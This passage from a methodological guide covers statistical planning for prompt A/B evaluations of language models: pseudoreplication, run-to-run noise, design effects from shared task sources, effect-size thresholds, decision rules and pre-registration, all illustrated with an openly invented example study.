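Suppose the team runs its 20 tasks ten times per arm. For each task, it pairs each run in arm A with the same-numbered run in arm B, then enters all 200 differences into a t-test. The test assumes the differences are independent, which gives a standard error of √(550 / 200) = 1.7 points. But the ten differences from each task share that task's true effect, so the standard error should be calculated from the 20 task averages, which gives √(145 / 20) = 2.7 points.

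If the new prompt had no effect on average, this analysis would give a significant result about 23% of the time instead of 5%. The false-positive rate rises with more repeats, from about 9% with three to 65% with 100, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one levels off at 2.2 points.

Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and distinguishes the unit of observation (a single response) from the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). For a conclusion about tasks, the unit of analysis is the task. Lin therefore advises planning sample sizes around the number of independent units rather than responses.

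The simplest remedy is to average each task's repeats, then analyse one difference per task, as the invented study does. A common alternative is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between tasks and between runs together. Lin notes that the two methods are mathematically equivalent when every task has the same number of runs, so a small study loses nothing by averaging.

Effect sizes can be misleading in a similar way. If the team ran arm A's 20 tasks repeatedly, the average score would have a standard deviation of 15 / √20 = 3.4 points across complete runs. Dividing the 5-point effect by this number gives 1.5, which many researchers would call very large, although d is 0.2 and d_z is 0.32. With 200 tasks the same calculation would give 4.7, even though the prompt would be no better, because an average over more tasks varies less.

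*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports a d of 10.98 for a small Llama model, probably for a similar reason. The model sorted 200 news articles into four topics. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.525 with no examples in the prompt to 0.866 with two. A d of 10.98 for that difference of 0.341 implies a standard deviation of only 0.031. If each answer counts as 0 or 1 and about half are right, the standard deviation between articles is about 0.5.

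The figure of 0.031 is close to the standard error of the overall F1 score, which is about 0.03 according to the paper's confidence intervals. It isn't run-to-run spread, since the study used temperature 0 and reports no repeated runs. But it seems to have the same fault as run-to-run spread, because both shrink as the number of articles grows. Dividing by the spread between articles instead would give a d of roughly 0.8.

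Dwivedi and Soni warn against reading 10.98 as a precise quantity and attribute it to the model failing unusually consistently without examples. However, their results for two other models show the same pattern. The d is 1.70 for Gemini Flash Lite and 2.14 for GPT-4o-mini, both "very large" on the paper's scale, yet neither improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.23 and 0.12). With 200 articles per condition, a true d of 1.70 would put the difference about 17 standard errors from zero.

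### These 20 tasks or tasks of this kind

The team can validly analyse individual runs if its claim covers only its own 20 tasks, because t then drops out of the standard error. With ten repeats per arm, the standard error is √(45 / 20) = 1.5 points. If the observed difference is 5 points, the 95% interval for these 20 tasks is about 2 to 8 points. The interval for tasks of this kind in general is wider, from −0.6 to 10.6 points, because it includes the variation between tasks.

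Both intervals are correct, and a report can give both if it labels them. The narrow one suits a company whose 20 tasks are the exact requests its product has to handle. It also suits a safety researcher who only wants to show that a change of prompt can alter behaviour somewhere. It doesn't support the claim that the new prompt makes the model more honest. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for calculating confidence intervals from run-to-run noise alone.

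The narrowest claim concerns a single task, where the repeated runs are the whole sample. *The Dice Roll Method* gives 15 to 25 repeats for a large effect, which applies to this case, and a medium effect needs 30 or more. With three repeats per prompt, the paper's rank-based test cannot give p below 0.05, because even complete separation of the two sets of scores has a 10% probability under chance.

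The same paper gives a rule for choosing the number of repeats when the aim is to tell questions apart. For 80% of the variance in the question averages to reflect real differences between questions, the number of repeats must be four times the ratio of run-to-run variance to between-question variance. For the task-level differences in the invented study, that is 4 × 450 / 100 = 18 repeats. With only three repeats, 60% of the variance in the 20 differences is run-to-run noise, so the team should be wary of explaining why the prompt "worked" on task 7 and "failed" on task 12.

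### How large run-to-run noise is in practice

Wang measured variation between questions and between runs for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. In paired comparisons with one run per question, the variation between runs was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run noise. The invented study is similar, with 10 points of variation between tasks and √450 ≈ 21 points between runs.

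The imbalance was larger when the models were nearly the same. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Run-to-run noise contributed a standard error about six times as large as differences between tasks did, so averaging 36 runs per task would let a team detect effects about a quarter as large. On HumanEval, averaging would reduce the smallest significant difference in a paired analysis from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

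This is consistent with the advice to add tasks first, because Wang's benchmarks have a fixed number of questions and only repeats can be added. New tasks would still be more efficient if they were available. Matching the precision of 36 runs of each of the 500 SWE-bench tasks would take about 9,250 tasks with one run each, which is roughly half as many runs in total. However, people are unlikely to write nearly 9,000 more programming tasks just to reduce computing.

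The number of tasks also limits what repeats can achieve. If t is 10 points, unlimited repeats leave a standard error of 0.4 points with 500 tasks and 2.2 points with 20. A large benchmark can therefore gain a lot from repeats before it nears the limit, while a small evaluation gets there quickly.

A small evaluation can still have enough power if t is small. If the ratio in the invented study were one sixth, as in the SWE-bench comparison, t would be 3.5 points instead of 10. About ten repeats would then give the 20 tasks 80% power to detect the 5-point effect, which no number of repeats could do with t at 10.

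It's unclear which case is more typical of system prompts. Two wordings of one prompt on one model may have nearly the same effect in every scenario, as two closely related models tend to solve the same problems. But an instruction such as "admit when you are unsure" may change a lot in scenarios where the model is likely to bluff and nothing in the others, which would make t large. Wang's data can't settle this because they all come from tests with right and wrong answers.

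The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between questions were larger at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures. This agrees with Miller's argument against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores.

### Tasks that share a source

So far each task has counted as an independent draw. But teams often produce tasks in families, for instance by changing the names and details in one scenario, and tasks in the same family tend to give similar results. A family's source is the template, document or code repository its tasks come from.

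The cost of using few sources is the **design effect**, the factor by which the variance of an average grows when tasks come in families:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of tasks per source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. The tasks from one source count as m separate tasks if ρ is 0 and as a single task if ρ is 1. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

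The same formula applies to repeats of one task. In the analysis of 200 run-level differences, m was 10 and ρ was 100 / 550 = 0.18, so the design effect was 2.6. The 200 differences carried as much information as about 76 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of the number of source templates on scores in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. For each number of templates, Qiu drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems and recorded how much one model's average score varied between sets. The last column of the table shows how often an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the model's score on the full pool of problems.

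| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for which template each problem came from. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten problems per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Writing more problems from the same templates hardly helps, since going from five to ten per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

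The measured ratio of 9.2 to 2.7, about 3.4, is larger than the 2.8 that the formula predicts (the square root of 7.7). Qiu attributes the difference to the limited supply of templates. A draw of 100 templates used up a large share of those available, which made the scores in the first row unusually stable. With a correction for this, predictions from a small pilot came within a few percent of the typical measured ratio.

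Other sources matter much less. The SWE-bench Verified tasks come from 12 code repositories, and their correlation within repositories was only about 0.037. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 random ones, because a small correlation adds up over 20 tasks per source. Miller found that the effect of shared sources also varies among reading tests. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H.

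These figures are for one model's score, but an A/B evaluation needs the correlation between task-level differences. That correlation may be much lower, because tasks from one template are often similar in difficulty, and subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes much of this shared difficulty. On SWE-bench, the typical correlation fell to 0.012 after Qiu allowed for difficulty. But if the prompt's effect depends on the scenario, the effect will tend to be similar across all variations of that scenario, and subtraction will not remove the resulting correlation.

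Suppose the team made its 20 tasks by writing four versions of each of five scenarios, and ρ for the differences is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 20 tasks give only as much information as eight independent ones. The minimum detectable effect rises from about 10 to at least 16 points. An analysis that ignored the scenarios would give false positives about 20% of the time.

Statistical corrections work poorly with so few sources. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each source before squaring them, to account for correlated errors among tasks from the same source. Lin warns that the usual version tends to be too small with fewer than about 20 sources, and regards results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole sources, and found that its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time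 with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data worked much better, with coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic sets.

A small team rarely has such data, but it can average the differences within each scenario and apply the t-test to the five averages, with a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 2.09. The interval will be wide, as it should be with only five scenarios. It is easier to avoid the problem by writing 20 different scenarios from the start.

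### Several wordings of one task

Repeats usually send identical text, so they can't show whether the result depends on how the task is phrased. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that benchmarks normally phrase each question only one way, and that the same people or process produce all the phrasings. A shared style may shift every score in the same direction, and adding questions from the same source would not reveal the shift.

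Jo and Wilson propose asking each question in several wordings and analysing those wordings as a cluster, so a question with five wordings still counts as one question. The method assumes that the effects of wording average out to zero over the natural ways of asking. No one can check this fully, because no one knows how often people would use each wording.

Varying the wording of tasks requires no extra runs. Instead of running one text three times per arm, the team can write three versions of each task and run each version once per arm. Both arms must use the same versions, or differences in wording will get mixed up with the effect of the prompt. Suppose that wording accounts for 36 of the 100 units of variance in t² and the scenario itself for 64. With three wordings, SD² becomes 64 + 36 / 3 + 450 / 3 = 226 instead of 250, and the number of tasks needed falls from 79 to 71. The gain in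 precision is small, but the result applies to more than one way of asking. Writing the versions and checking that they mean the same thing takes time.

However, wordings can't replace tasks. *The Dice Roll Method* compared 250 questions about brands with five versions of one question about gifts. With five repeats, 96% of the variance in the averages for the 250 questions reflected real differences between the questions. For the five versions, the estimate was 27%, with an interval from 0% to 52%. An earlier edition of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but its calculations rested on synthetic data. The corrected edition withdraws those recommendations and recommends a pilot study instead.

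A study of wording can easily end up with too few tasks. Suppose a team wants to know how 25 rewordings change a model's behaviour. It picks three base tasks and runs each original 20 times and each of its 25 rewordings four times, for a total of 360 runs. Repeating the originals more often makes sense because all 25 comparisons use them. With one baseline and g alternatives, the most efficient ratio of baseline repeats to repeats of each alternative is about √g to 1, which here is the five to one that the team used.

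The weakness is having only three base tasks. If t and w are the same as in the invented study, the minimum detectable effect for any one rewording on tasks of this kind is about 42 points. Using thirteen base tasks, with one run of each original and each rewording, would take 338 runs and lower it to about 20 points. With 25 comparisons, the team would also have to guard against false positives, which raises both minimum detectable effects.

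With reworded tasks, each arm of the hypothetical study still has only one system prompt, so the result applies only to those two prompts. Another wording of the same instruction might work better or worse.

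## Setting the effect-size threshold before seeing the data

A sample-size calculation starts from the effect that the team wants to detect. The team doesn't know the true effect, so it has to choose the smallest difference that would matter and use that as its threshold. Testing whether the difference is zero can't replace this choice, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same average score. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) make this point in *JudgeSense*, their study of how rewording an instruction changes a judge model's verdicts. If the two wordings produce different distributions of answers at all, the hypothesis of zero effect is false before anyone collects data, and rejecting it mainly shows that the sample was large enough.

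The team has to set the threshold before seeing the data because otherwise it can fit the threshold to the result. If the new prompt has no effect, the estimated d_z from 20 tasks reaches 0.4 about 4% of the time. But the estimate is above zero half the time, and a team that sets its threshold just below whatever positive estimate it gets will succeed in all of those cases. In *Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, Lakens says that a test is severe if it is likely to prove a prediction wrong when it is wrong. Choosing the threshold afterwards removes the chance of proving the prediction wrong. Lakens also wants researchers to justify why their smallest effect of interest matters to other people.

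### Where a threshold can come from

Many published thresholds have little justification. In *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025) reviewed 60 thresholds from psychology studies that tested whether an effect exceeded a minimum size. Researchers gave no justification for 29% of the thresholds and took another 25% from effect sizes in earlier studies. They set 10% of the thresholds after the study, and the timing was unclear for 17%.

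The best basis for a threshold is usually practical cost or harm. Lakens gives an example in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, another chapter of the same textbook. If people would pay about 40 dollars to avoid a day of eye irritation, a treatment that costs 20 dollars a year has to prevent at least half a day of irritation per year. The same arithmetic works for a longer prompt that adds 300 dollars a month to the computing bill of a product handling 10,000 requests a month. If each failure costs 2 dollars in staff time, the prompt pays for itself by preventing 150 failures a month, so the threshold is a 1.5 percentage point drop in the failure rate.

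A threshold of this kind can be far too small to test. If 10% of tasks are discordant, detecting a 1.5-point improvement takes about 3,500 tasks. Also, a point on a 0-to-100 score for, say, honesty has no price. One solution is to ask people what they notice. In a study that Lakens describes, people filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart. Those who said their mood had changed "a little" had moved by just under 0.3 on a five-point scale, which could serve as a threshold. A team could similarly show reviewers pairs of responses, ask which pairs differ a little in quality, and use the average score gap in those pairs. This requires a small study of its own, and it can set the threshold too high, because a change that nobody notices in one response may still matter across a million responses.

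**A theory's prediction** can also supply a threshold. Lakens cites a hypothesis that women's faces redden slightly during the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle as a signal to men. The signal could work only if men could see it, so the smallest visible change in redness was the natural threshold. Researchers measured 22 women and found a real increase that was too small to see, which counted against the hypothesis. Theories about prompts are seldom this specific. For example, the hypothesis that a model will be more honest if the prompt mentions honesty is compatible with an improvement of any size.

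**Earlier results** are easier to find, but they are more useful for planning a sample size than for setting a threshold. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how a chatbot's style affects its users, noted that similar studies often reported a d between 0.25 and 0.40, and recruited 470 people for three conditions. That is about 157 per condition, enough for 80% power at d = 0.32 but only about 60% at 0.25. Results used this way should come from large studies, since small ones tend to exaggerate effects. They are a poor basis for a threshold because, as Riesthuis and Cribbie argue, the size of past effects doesn't show which effects matter. Cohen's labels have the same weakness. *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of moral decisions, uses Cohen's "medium" value to set the sample size for a test of whether the order of the options changes a model's choice. That makes the calculation possible,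 but it gives no reason to ignore a smaller effect.

Replications are an exception because they test the earlier study. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed setting the threshold at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For an original study with 20 tasks, this is a d_z of 0.36, or 5.7 points in the invented study. A replication with 50 tasks would have about an 80% chance of ruling out an effect that large if the true effect were zero. The 33% is arbitrary, as Lakens admits. A replication that rules out 5.7 points shows that the original study was too small to find any effect that does exist, but a smaller effect could still be worth having.

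Finally, a team can ask **what effect size its budget allows it to detect**. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) compares methods on eight data sets from an established benchmark and reports that the smallest effect it can detect with 80% power is a d of about 1.05. Reporting this figure is honest and useful to readers, but treating it as the smallest effect that matters would be circular, because a team could then make any effect count as unimportant by running fewer tasks. Lakens allows budget-based thresholds only for the resource question of whether studies of the usual size are large enough for the effect in question.

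The team therefore needs two numbers, a threshold based on consequences and a minimum detectable effect based on the design. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which covers studies where people compare two models' outputs, counts a pilot as underpowered whenever the minimum detectable effect exceeds the effect of interest. In the invented study, the minimum detectable effect is 10 points. If the team's threshold is 5 points, it can add tasks or call the study a pilot, but it shouldn't raise the threshold to 10 to make the design look adequate.

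### Points or standard deviations

A threshold of d_z = 0.4 corresponds to a smaller difference in points when the team runs each task more times, because repeats shrink the standard deviation of the task-level differences.

| Repeats per task and arm | SD of task-level differences | d_z of the true 5-point effect | Points needed for d_z = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 0.21 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
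| 10 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

The new prompt falls short of the threshold with three repeats and exceeds it with ten, although its effect on the model is the same. If the team registers d_z = 0.4 without fixing the number of repeats, it can later make the threshold easier to meet by running more of them.

The standard deviation is also estimated from the same few tasks. In 95% of studies like the invented one, the estimate would fall between 10.8 and 20.8 points, so a d_z of 0.4 could correspond to anything from 4.3 to 8.3 points. For this reason, Lakens recommends raw units for equivalence tests (tests of whether an effect is small enough to ignore) and warns that setting the bounds in d biases the tests.

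The d based on the spread of scores depends less on the number of repeats. In the invented study it would be 0.18 with one repeat and 0.21 with ten. But it still depends on how varied the tasks are, and researchers can easily divide by the wrong standard deviation. The very large d values that Dwivedi and Soni reported for few-shot prompting would all have passed a threshold of 0.4.

A threshold in points avoids these problems, and people who know the product can argue about whether it is right. It applies to only one scoring scale, so a team that changes its rubric has to justify the number again. The team still needs to estimate the standard deviation to choose the number of tasks, but a wrong estimate affects the study's power, not the threshold.

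### Three decision rules

The rule "we will adopt the prompt if the effect is at least 0.4" can be read in three ways. The examples below use a threshold of d_z = 0.4, which is 6.3 points in the invented study with three repeats.

Under the **estimate-only rule**, the prompt passes if the observed effect reaches 0.4. The table shows how often this happens.

| Tasks | No true effect | True d_z = 0.2 | True d_z = 0.4 | True d_z = 0.6 |
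|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| 20 | 4% | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 8% | 50% | 92% |

These figures assume the standard deviation is known. If the team divides by an estimate of it, a useless prompt passes slightly more often, about 21% of the time with five tasks and 12% with ten.

With five tasks, the rule is nearly worthless. A developer who tries five useless prompts, each on its own set of five tasks, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them pass. With 20 tasks, the false-positive rate is tolerable, but the invented prompt still passes 35% of the time, even though its true effect of 5 points is below the threshold.

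The **dual-criterion rule** also requires the result to be statistically significant. The name comes from drug trials, where Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2019) recommend the rule in *Beyond p-values* for deciding whether to continue developing a drug. They treat a result that meets only one criterion as inconclusive and look at other evidence.

In small studies the threshold in this rule does nothing. With 20 tasks a significant result needs a t of 2.09, which means an observed d_z of at least 2.09 / √20 = 0.47. Any result that is significant has therefore already passed 0.4. Roychoudhury and colleagues give a formula for the sample size at which the threshold begins to matter:

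n = (1.96 × SD / threshold)².

For a d_z of 0.4 this gives 24 tasks, or 27 with the larger multiplier of the t-test. A team that registers this rule with 20 tasks should say that the rule actually requires an observed d_z of 0.47, or about 7.4 points.

With 50 tasks the threshold affects the decision, because an observed d_z of 0.28 is significant but the prompt needs 0.4 to pass. If the true effect is exactly 0.4, the result will be significant about 79% of the time but pass only 50% of the time, and adding tasks will not change the 50%. Roychoudhury and colleagues say the rule should work this way, because there is no reason to favour either decision when the true effect is exactly at the threshold. Adding tasks makes prompts with true effects above 0.4 pass more often and those with true effects below 0.4 pass less often.

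The team should therefore plan its sample size around an effect larger than the threshold. With 50 tasks, the true d_z has to be 0.52 for an 80% chance of passing. Roychoudhury and colleagues describe a lung-cancer trial in which patients typically had five months before their disease progressed, and experts judged that a new drug should add at least two. That corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.7, meaning the disease progresses at 70% of the usual rate. At least 52 patients had to show progression for this threshold to matter. The planners chose 70 such patients, which gave a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.6 a 74% chance of success and one with a ratio of 0.5 a 92% chance.

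Under the **minimum-effect rule**, the whole confidence interval has to lie above the threshold. A pass supports the claim that the true effect is larger than 0.4, which a pass under either of the other rules does not. But with 20 tasks, the observed difference has to be more than 6.3 + 7.4 = 13.7 points, and the true difference has to be more than 16 points for 80% power.

| Rule | Tasks | No true effect | True d_z = 0.2 | True d_z = 0.4 | True d_z = 0.6 | True d_z = 0.8 |
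|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-criterion | 20 | 2.5% | 13% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| Dual-criterion | 50 | 0.2% | 8% | 50% | 92% | over 99% |
| Minimum-effect | 20 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 13% | 40% |
| Minimum-effect | 50 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 28% | 79% |

Lowering the threshold reduces the required sample, but a study can still need many more tasks than it would for a test against zero. Showing that a true effect of 0.4 exceeds 0.2 takes 7.85 / (0.4 − 0.2)², or about 200 tasks, while showing that it exceeds zero takes 52. Planners often overlook this difference. Half of the thresholds that Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed came with a power analysis, but only 7 of those 30 analyses were for a test against the threshold. The rest could easily have led to samples that were much too small for that test.

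For 10 to 50 tasks, the dual-criterion rule is the most sensible of the three. The estimate-only rule passes too many prompts whose apparent effect is noise, especially at the lower end of that range, and the minimum-effect rule rejects nearly every prompt. A prompt that passes the dual-criterion rule probably has some effect, and the best estimate of that effect is large enough to matter, though the true effect may still be below the threshold.

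### Three evaluations from 2026

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, describe a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups alike. One part gives the model pairs of ordinary requests that differ only in the group they mention, and uses an exact McNemar test to check whether it refuses one side more often. The original plan had 30 pairs. If 30% of them were discordant, the test would have nine to use, and 91% of the refusals in those nine would have to fall on the same side for 80% power. They decided that this would detect only flagrant bias and raised the number to 50 pairs, which lowers the required share to 84%.

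The smallest detectable gap in refusal rates falls from about 25 percentage points to 20. The authors acknowledge that the larger test still finds only strong asymmetries. Detecting a three-to-one imbalance requires about 30 discordant pairs, so 60% of the 50 pairs would have to be discordant. Human raters also have to check 600 responses per model instead of 540.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily also built a minimum subset size into the analysis software, which gives any subset with fewer than 25 pairs a confidence interval and the label "insufficient sample", but no significance test. This is a good rule for a small team to copy, because it removes the temptation to test small subsets that look interesting. It may yet apply to their own work, since they had written only 16 of the 50 refusal pairs when they published the plan in October 2026, before running any model. The plan fixes what the test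 can detect, but its hypotheses cover asymmetry of any size, so it leaves open how much unequal treatment would count as unfair.

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, propose something similar for quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Researchers often report that quantization causes only a "small" loss of accuracy when their test could not have detected a small loss. The paper proposes registering the minimum detectable effect in advance, using the formula given earlier for paired passes and failures. With 500 questions, of which the two versions of the model disagree on 10%, this minimum is 4.0 percentage points. Researchers would report any smaller observed difference as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size", and would not call it "small".

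Their template has five lines. In the first four, the researcher states the number of paired questions, the significance level and power, an upper limit for the disagreement rate with a reason for it, and the resulting minimum detectable effect. In the last, the researcher promises to keep the result for every question and to recalculate if disagreement is higher than assumed. A pilot study shows why keeping these results matters. Of 16 comparisons between full and quantized models, the largest difference was 3.2 points. That is below the minimum detectable effect if the versions disagree on 10% of questions, but above it if they disagree on 5%, when the minimum is 2.8 points. Zhuang and colleagues had not kept the individual results, so they couldn't tell which minimum applied.

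In a small study, the recalculation rule can force a team to recalculate even when its assumed disagreement rate was correct, because the rule compares that rate with the upper end of a confidence interval for the observed rate. If a team assumes 20% disagreement and finds exactly that, in four tasks out of 20, the upper end is still about 40%, so the team has to recalculate. With 20 tasks, it is better to assume a high rate from the start.

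*JudgeSense* set its threshold too late for it to count as pre-registered. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judge models the same items under two wordings of the instruction. They measured how much more often each judge's verdict changed between the two wordings than when they repeated the identical instruction. They treated a loss of agreement below 0.02, or two items in a hundred, as too small to matter. They had registered the measure and the main analysis before the full study, but set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They disclose this and call the threshold "declared".

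| Task for the judge | Average loss of agreement | Different from zero? | Shown to exceed 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 0.181 | yes | yes |
| Checking a fact | 0.057 | yes | yes |
| Choosing the better response | 0.045 | yes | no |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 0.034 | yes | no |

All four averages are above 0.02 and significantly different from zero, so all four would pass the dual-criterion rule. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the stricter minimum-effect rule, which only two pass. The threshold matters just as much as the rule. With their standard errors and correction for multiple tests, all four tasks would have passed at a threshold of 0.01, but only coherence at 0.03. There is no sign that they chose 0.02 to get a particular answer, and the result for coherence would hold at almost any reasonable threshold. But the result for fact-checking depends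 on a threshold they picked after seeing some of the data, so it deserves less confidence.

### The case for estimates without thresholds

Some statisticians prefer to report only an estimate with its interval, without a threshold. A threshold of 6.3 points separates an observed effect of 6.2 from one of 6.4, although the two results are practically the same evidence. The same effect can also have different consequences for different readers, such as a hospital and a games company. No single threshold suits both, but each can compare the interval with its own needs.

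Roychoudhury and colleagues describe a precision design, which fixes the width of the interval instead of the power. It suits cases where nobody can justify a threshold. In the invented study, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 41 tasks, and one of plus or minus 2 points requires about 240.

A team usually has to decide whether to deploy the new prompt or keep the old one. If it hasn't written down a threshold, it will apply an unwritten one after seeing the result, and nobody can then work out how often its procedure approves useless prompts. Lakens holds that researchers who make claims should know the error rates of those claims, while those who prefer not to make claims can present the full range of uncertainty and leave the conclusion to readers. He also argues that a prediction that doesn't specify a smallest effect can never fail, because its defenders can always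 answer a disappointing replication by saying that the effect is a little smaller than they thought.

The objection is right about reporting. A team with a threshold should still publish the estimate and interval so that others can apply their own standards. The objection is weaker when a study will decide whether a prompt goes into use, because the team then needs a threshold in advance, even a rough one. If the study only explores how a model behaves, or if nobody can say how much a one-point difference on the scale matters, planning for a narrow interval is more honest than taking 0.4 from a textbook.

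## Writing the pre-registration and keeping to it

A threshold is credible only if others can check that the team chose it before the results came in. A public registry, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, lets them check this by recording when the team filed its plan.

### What registration changes

Registration exposes choices that a team makes after seeing its results. In *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens gives the example of a researcher who runs a two-sided test, gets p = 0.08, then decides that a one-sided test was appropriate and reports p = 0.04. A researcher who does this whenever it helps has a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5%. If the plan names the two-sided test, readers can see the switch.

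Pre-registration also makes null results easier to find, because the plan stays on the registry even if the team never publishes. Lakens cites a comparison of trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Before registration became compulsory, 17 of 30 published trials (57%) reported a significant result, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so registration might not explain the whole drop.

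Registration does not increase power, so the invented study has a 27% chance of detecting its true effect with or without a plan. Registration also does not remove bias from the tasks or the judge. If a judge model scores longer answers higher and the new prompt produces longer ones, a registered study will report the same false improvement as an unregistered one. Gelman (2017) made the general point, in discussing a pre-registered parapsychology project, that better incentives are "no substitute for good measurements".

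### How many choices a study leaves open

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that a researcher can adjust until the desired result appears. Some, such as which outliers to remove, are familiar from other sciences, but others are specific to language models. For example, a researcher can switch models after a disappointing first result, let the model reason longer in one arm, or retry failed answers only when a retry is likely to help. Few of these choices are visible in the published paper.

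The rule for scoring refusals can reverse a result. Suppose arm A averages 60 points over 60 runs. In arm B, which uses the new prompt, the model refuses to answer in 6 runs and averages 65 in the other 54. If the team excludes the refusals, arm B scores 5 points higher than arm A. If it counts them as zero, arm B averages 58.5, which is 1.5 points lower than arm A. Both rules are defensible, and the team should pick one before it knows which favours the new prompt.

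Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, the tendency of people to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present the agreement as a robustness check.

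The range is probably wider than most researchers could exploit. Each combination used only one question, and results averaged over all five questions would vary less. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between models. Vaccaro presents the range as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. Still, a reader who sees one result without knowing how many combinations the researcher tried can't tell how typical it is.

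### A plan for the invented study

Vaccaro's template for a pre-registration covers these choices. It requires word-for-word prompts because small changes in formatting can alter behaviour, and the exact model version because a name like "GPT-4" can refer to several. A shorter version of the template would suit the invented study.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does prompt B change the average score on tasks of this kind, compared with prompt A? |
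| Prompts | Full text of both, in an attached file |
| Model | Provider and dated version name; all runs within two days, alternating between arms |
| Settings | Temperature 1, at most 2,000 tokens per answer, no tools, a new conversation for each run |
| Tasks | 20 attached scenarios, each from a different source, none used in the pilot |
| Repeats | Three per task and arm, 120 runs in total |
| Exclusions and refusals | One retry after a technical error. Refusals score 0. A task with no valid run in one arm drops out of both |
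| Judge | Named version of a judge model, with the attached rubric and no information about which arm an answer came from |
| Primary outcome | Mean of the task-level differences, in points |
| Test | Two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level |
| Threshold and decision | Adopt B if p is below 0.05 and the mean difference is at least +5 points; otherwise keep A |
| Power | 27% for a true effect of 5 points; minimum detectable effect of 10 points, if the standard deviation is 15.8 |
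| Stopping rule | One analysis, after all 120 runs; no extra tasks or repeats |
| Pilot history | Four wordings of prompt B, tried on five other tasks; the registered one scored highest |
| Exploratory analyses | Answer length and results by topic, with no claims of significance |

The power entry is partly for the team's own benefit, since people who have to write down "27%" may decide to write 60 more tasks first. The pilot history shows how much searching came before the registered test. Vaccaro regards trying fifteen wordings as legitimate development, but readers should know about it because the winning wording may have won by luck.

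A team that doesn't want to publish its scenarios yet, because they might end up in a model's training data, can register a hash of the file instead. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. When the team later releases the scenarios, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since registration.

Lakens recommends registering the analysis script too, after testing it on simulated data. For the invented study, the team could generate 1,000 artificial data sets with no effect and 1,000 with a true effect of 5 points. The script should find about 50 significant results in the first group and 270 in the second. If it finds about 90 in the first group, it is probably treating the three repeats of each task as independent. This check takes an afternoon at most and also reveals decision rules that no data could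 satisfy.

Some details depend on a pilot. Vaccaro's template allows for this if the team writes the rule for using the pilot in advance, such as switching to a harder backup set if accuracy exceeds 90%. Lin suggests registering in two stages, first the plan for developing and validating the test, then the experiment itself. A team that plans to check its result with other models or wordings should list them all beforehand and report every one, because results from three models named in advance are much better evidence than the best three results out of six.

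### Two objections

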